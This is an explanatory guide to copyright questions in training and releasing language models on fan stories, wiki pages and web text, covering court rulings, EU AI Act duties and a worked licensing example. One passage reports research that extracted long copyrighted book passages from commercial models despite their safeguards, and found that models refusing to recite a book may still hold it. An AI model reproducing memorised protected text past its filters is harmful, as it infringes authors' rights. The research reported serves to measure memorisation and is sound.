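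Rewriting a restricted work with a language model does not remove the copyright problem. The developer has to copy a fan story to feed it into the model, and this developer has ruled out relying on a copyright exception. The new version may also be an adaptation if it closely follows the original's scenes, dialogue or characters. A developer could extract plain facts from a news report, but the "facts" of a television series are inventions, and the publisher of the *Seinfeld* quiz book lost in court for copying them.

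Model providers may also restrict how their output is used, as OpenAI does for developing competing models. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), about a Tamil language model, gives two more examples from tools that read text in images. Sarvam AI requires written permission to train AI models on its tool's output, and the other tool's licence treats a model trained substantially on its output as a derivative. Such terms matter most to developers who accepted them.

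The Agaram developers had decided to let leading commercial models plan the work and write code, but not write the replies their model would learn from. An audit of their fine-tuning data nevertheless found text from such models in two places. At another stage of training, they had also used two public datasets that other people had made with such models. One was a Tamil translation of Stanford University's Alpaca instructions, labelled GPL-3.0, a software licence that allows commercial use. The original Alpaca data has a non-commercial licence, and its creators ask that models trained on it be used only for research. The Agaram developers hold that a trained model is not a copy or adaptation of its data, but acknowledge that the question is unsettled.

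### Buying what is missing

Licensed text can fill gaps in open text. The GPT-NL Public Corpus has little recent information, so the project also trains on about 25 billion Dutch tokens supplied under agreements with the Netherlands' news publishers and other partners. That is more than two-thirds as much Dutch text as in the public corpus. In return, the project gave up some openness and will publish only descriptions of these datasets, not the text.

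The same approach could work for fiction, though most academic groups could not afford a large library at publishers' prices. A group with little money could ask individual authors for permission instead. It would do best to start with original stories, because fan fiction would often also need permission from the owner of the series.

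## What can be released, and what passes to later users

A developer who is allowed to train on a text may still have no right to release anything afterwards. What the recipient ends up with depends on the form of the release.

| Release | Rights involved | What the recipient gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Copying and distribution | A complete copy | Copies survive after the host removes the original |
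| Excerpts | The same, if an excerpt contains enough of the author's expression | Passages | Someone can join overlapping excerpts |
| Addresses with a download script | Usually none in the list itself; EU law may restrict links to unauthorised copies | Directions for making their own copies | Dead links and changed pages |
| Metadata only | Few in copyright; privacy law may apply | Facts about the works | Usernames may identify writers |
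| Gated access | The same as full text, plus a contract | A complete copy, on conditions | One recipient can leak the files |
| Model weights | Copying and distribution of any memorised passages; perhaps adaptation | A model they can run and change | The developer cannot recall it or enforce its filters |
| Hosted model | Copying on the server; copying and perhaps communication to the public in answers | Answers only | Filters miss passages |

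### Text, excerpts and links

Anyone who publishes full text needs the right to distribute every work in it. Removing the files later stops downloads only from that host, as the AO3 takedown showed. People also copy datasets without meaning to evade a removal. A Hugging Face user named yrtsk has duplicated trentmkelly's list of AO3 works. If trentmkelly deleted a writer's entry, it would remain in the duplicate.

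No fixed number of words makes an excerpt safe to publish. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that even eleven words can be protected if they express the author's own creative choices. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, partly because they were the most important passages. Google's book search, which a US court found lawful, permanently withholds one snippet on every page and one page in ten so that nobody can assemble a whole book. A compiler who publishes samples of fan stories should use the same samples in every release, because new random samples would eventually add up to the full text.

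Each person who runs a download script makes their own copies, and trentmkelly's card makes users "solely responsible" for what they do with the stories. Users are responsible for the copies they make, but that does not protect a compiler who directs people to unlawful ones. In a 2016 case about leaked *Playboy* photographs, the Court of Justice held that linking to works posted without consent can infringe if the person linking knew or should have known. The court presumes that knowledge when someone links for profit. A list of AO3 addresses is less likely to infringe than a list of links to subtitle files that the studios never authorised, because the AO3 writers posted the stories themselves.

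Links also stop working over time. If 5% of the listed pages disappear each year, about 77% remain after five years, so teams that run the same script in different years train on different text. A link that still works may lead to a revised story, or to an unrelated site if someone else has bought the domain. The compiler can publish a checksum for each text, which lets users detect a change but not recover the original. trentmkelly's list gives chapter and word counts, so a user could notice that a story has grown.

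Releasing metadata without addresses avoids most of these problems, but it gives a language model little to learn from. The writers' own summaries are protected text like the stories, so the compiler should leave them out.

Gated access requires people to identify themselves, accept conditions or wait for approval before they download a dataset. The compiler is still distributing copies, so gating does not replace permission from the copyright owners. Gating can help where the law allows limited sharing. German law lets research organisations share mined texts with a defined group for joint non-commercial research, and with outsiders who check the quality of the work. Access must end when the research or checking ends. A form that approves every applicant would not meet those conditions.

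### Whether weights contain copies

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Once it has begun a passage, its chance of reproducing the rest exactly is the product of the probabilities of the remaining tokens:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the passage in about 37% of attempts. At 50% per token, which is high for ordinary prose, it will do so about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A model that has only learned a writer's style will therefore almost never reproduce a long passage by chance, so one that does so readily has stored the passage in some form. Courts disagree about when that counts as a copy under copyright law.

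On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* cites evidence that the tokens of memorised text often had probabilities close to 100%, as in the calculation above.

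According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the court held that OpenAI acted unlawfully by storing song lyrics in its model's parameters and repeating them in answers. It ruled that the text-mining exception did not apply because memorising a song serves no continuing mining purpose and leaves a copy in the finished model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany.

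In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court found infringement in the mere possibility of reconstructing a work, even without a physical copy inside the model. Wyczik thinks this stretches the meaning of reproduction and undermines the text-mining exceptions. The objection would be strong if reconstruction took an elaborate search or a prompt containing most of the text. The US Copyright Office's comparison with compressed files suggests that it is weaker where a short request returns the lyrics.

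The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and the appeal was still pending when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported another GEMA victory at the same court on 31 July 2026. Under that judgment, which is not final either, the song generator Suno needs consent to copy or train on six songs, including "Forever Young", which it admitted using during development.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its claim over training, so the remaining question was whether Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" that the company had brought into the UK. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible item such as a model can be an infringing copy,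 but only if it is or contains a copy. Getty argued that it was enough that training had involved copying. Smith disagreed and found that Stable Diffusion had never stored any of Getty's pictures.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Smith found that the model stored no copies of the works, whereas the Munich judges had lyrics that the model had reproduced. Slaughter and May conclude that importing a model trained abroad does not infringe on this ground if its weights do not store copies of the work. A model that could reproduce a Getty caption word for word might fail that condition even in an English court, but Smith did not have to decide how much of a work a model must be able to reproduce before it contains a copy.

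Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that Smith gave Getty permission to appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. The appeal does not include the dropped claim over training.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) may not settle the matter soon. The Munich judges cited *Like Company v. Google* as a case that would clarify the law, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 3 November 2026 the Advocate General, an adviser whose opinion does not bind the judges, recommended that the Court decline to answer the questions about training. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons: nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press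 publication. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) discusses training anyway but describes some of these views as provisional, including the view that the text-mining exception usually covers training if the developer had lawful access and respected opt-outs.

### What people have extracted from models

Evidence of memorisation has grown stronger since courts first heard these arguments. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers obtained long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models, despite their safeguards. They counted only long, continuous stretches of nearly identical text, which excluded short matches that could arise by chance. The paper also cites earlier work in which researchers easily extracted some books from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with downloadable weights.

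*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that models can still contain the text of copyrighted books they refuse to recite, and that further training can make them reproduce it. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model contains no copy.

These studies looked for books, and a famous novel may appear many times in a training set through quotations and pirated copies. A fan story that appears once is less likely to be memorised. The results do not establish that a model contains every work it trained on, so a fan writer would still need evidence that it contains their own story. Before a release, a developer can test for memorisation by giving the model the openings of a sample of documents and comparing its continuations with the originals. Long matches show a problem, but finding none does not rule one out, because another prompt might produce them.

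### Weights and hosted models

If a court follows the Munich reasoning, anyone who stores a model containing memorised lyrics on a server in Germany also makes a copy of those lyrics, and the developer's licence on the weights does not permit that copy.

A developer who hosts the model keeps control of it and can block a passage within hours of a complaint. The location of the servers may matter too. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters the UK, because Stability keeps the web version on servers abroad. If Getty won its appeal, Stability might still be able to offer the web version there. The part of the Munich court's order that concerns storage is similarly confined to Germany.

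Hosting brings another risk when the model looks up web pages to answer a question, a technique called grounding or retrieval-augmented generation, because the answer can reproduce an article that was never in the training data. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, summarises Szpunar's proposed limits. Facts in the news are free to use, but a chatbot infringes if it gets around a paywall or a block on scraping, or if its answer copies an article's wording so recognisably and extensively that nobody needs to read the original. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such use is part of its business model, or if it fails to take the precautions expected of a careful operator. A provider who links to the source and summarises it briefly is in a better position than one who retells it closely, though neither can be sure until the judges rule.

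Developers who build an application on a model often omit the model's licence terms. Jewitt and colleagues found that, of 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model, 314 had dropped StarCoder's use restrictions from their labels. Another project, ai-gradio, used a model licensed for non-commercial purposes but declared no licence. Jewitt and colleagues advise model publishers to list every training dataset and its licence on the model's card, which gives later users a place to start checking.

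### What a removal request can undo

A removal request works best before anyone trains on the text. The host can delete the file, the compiler can omit the work from the next version, and developers who have not started training can filter it out. The compiler can also publish a list of removed record numbers with each version, so that users can delete those records from their own copies. The list should not repeat the titles or usernames that the writers wanted removed.

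Deleting a source file after training leaves the model's weights unchanged. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court recognised that developers cannot easily remove training data from a model but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. The firm suggests filters that block reproductions, internal rules on outputs, and licences or retraining for future versions.

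A filter stops a hosted model from displaying a passage, but the passage stays in the weights. Further training can make the model less likely to produce the passage, but the experiments on refusals suggest it may remain in the weights. Retraining from scratch without the work removes its direct influence, provided that no copies remain elsewhere in the data. This is reasonable when a new training run is already planned, but very expensive as a response to one fan writer's request. None of these measures changes models that people have already downloaded or built from the old weights.

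A regulator can also order a company to delete its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures. That was a consumer protection case involving one company's own models, not weights that thousands of people had downloaded. When copyright owners ask only for deletion of the training files, as in Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, existing models stay in use.

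### EU duties for model providers

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other paperwork but not from these duties.

Under the European Commission's template for training-data summaries, published in July 2025, a provider names the main public datasets and gives a general description of licensed collections, user data and synthetic text. For scraped text, the provider lists the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken, or fewer if it is a small company. It does not list individual works, so a fan writer might learn that a provider scraped AO3 but not whether it took their story. Szpunar points to the summary as a way for copyright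 owners to check whether a provider respected their opt-outs. The check is weak because the list does not show whether the provider copied a site before or after the opt-out.

The Act set these dates:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
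| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must also comply |

Small models usually fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. By that estimate, the larger training run of Comma, the 7-billion-parameter model built on permitted text, took about 8 × 10²² operations, just below the threshold. Someone who modifies an existing model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The copyright rules themselves have no such threshold.

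### A corpus labelled "mit"

In an invented example, somebody uploads a corpus of 100,000 documents under the tag "mit". Tracing the documents to their sources shows 40,000 fan stories, 20,000 fan-wiki pages under CC BY-SA, 15,000 subtitle files for films and 25,000 web pages, of which 5,000 are under CC BY. The uploader wrote none of the documents, so the MIT tag covers at most the uploader's own additions. No use of the whole corpus has every owner's permission, but each record names its source, so a developer can separate the parts.

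Judged by their licences alone, the 20,000 wiki pages and 5,000 CC BY pages are usable, a total of 25,000 documents. Before relying on that figure, the developer should remove transcripts and long quotations from the wiki pages and confirm that the CC BY notices apply to the text. The pages' authors offer these licences directly to every recipient, so the uploader's false label does not cancel them.

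| Part | Documents | Private research at an EU university | Published dataset | Commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan stories | 40,000 | Yes, after collecting them again | Addresses only | No |
| Wiki pages, CC BY-SA | 20,000 | Yes | Full text, with credit and the same licence | Yes if hosted; some risk if the weights are public |
| Subtitle files | 15,000 | No | No | No |
| Web pages, CC BY | 5,000 | Yes | Full text, with credit | Yes |
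| Other web pages | 20,000 | Yes, after collecting them again | Addresses only | In the EU, after removing opt-outs |

For private research, a European university can use more than the licensed documents under the exception for scientific research. The exception requires lawful access, and the uploader had no right to distribute the stories or the unlicensed pages. The university should therefore use the addresses to collect those 60,000 documents again from the public sites, though some will have gone. It should leave out the subtitle files, because the studios did not authorise the site they came from. That gives it at most 85,000 documents, which it must store securely and not publish. An American university would have to rely on fair use.

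In a published dataset, the compiler can include the 25,000 licensed documents in full. Keeping the wiki pages and the CC BY pages in separate files, each under its own licence, makes clear which terms apply. For the other 60,000 stories and web pages, the compiler can publish addresses and checksums without usernames, but should first remove any pages that copied somebody else's work, because of the EU rule on links. The dataset should include none of the subtitles, though a researcher could publish the titles of the films.

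**A commercial model.** A company that fine-tunes a hosted model can use the 25,000 licensed documents, because the credit and share-alike terms don't apply to private training. If it plans to publish the weights, it is safer to train on only the 5,000 CC BY pages, because courts have not decided whether a model is an adaptation of its training text. In the EU, the company can add any of the other 20,000 web pages whose owners have not opted out, again collecting them from the original sites.

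The fan stories are a poor choice for the commercial model, because AO3's terms forbid scraping for commercial use and a paid story generator has a weaker fair use defence than a general assistant. In the EU, the terms may also count as an opt-out. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar thinks terms written in ordinary language can count as one if current crawlers reliably interpret them.

The project is too small to make the company a provider under the AI Act. If the 25,000 documents average 1,000 tokens each, training an 8-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, far less than a third of 10²³. The company should still record its sources, because a customer may need that information.

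The compiler who publishes the dataset could attach this statement in place of the "mit" tag:

> **Licence statement, version 1.0, 5 December 2026**
>
> No single licence covers this collection. The "wiki" folder contains pages under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike, and the "web" folder contains pages under Creative Commons Attribution. Each record gives the licence and its version, the author's name where the source supplied one, the original address and any changes we made. Anyone who shares these pages must keep that information and follow the licence on each page. The "links" file gives addresses and checksums for works that we do not own and cannot license. We grant no permission to copy them, so anyone who downloads them needs the owner's permission or a legal exception that applies. We license our own scripts and annotations under the MIT licence in LICENSE-MIT, which does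 not apply to anyone else's text. We have checked the licences as described in SOURCES, but we may have made mistakes. You can report a mistake or ask us to remove a work by writing to the address below. If you ask us to remove a work, we will leave it out of the next version and add its record number to the "removed" file. We ask all users to delete the records listed there from their copies.

On Hugging Face, the compiler could upload the two folders as separate datasets tagged "cc-by-sa" and "cc-by", with the exact version numbers, so that someone who reads only the label sees the right terms. If the link list is released as a third dataset, its tag should be "other" and its licence file should contain this statement.
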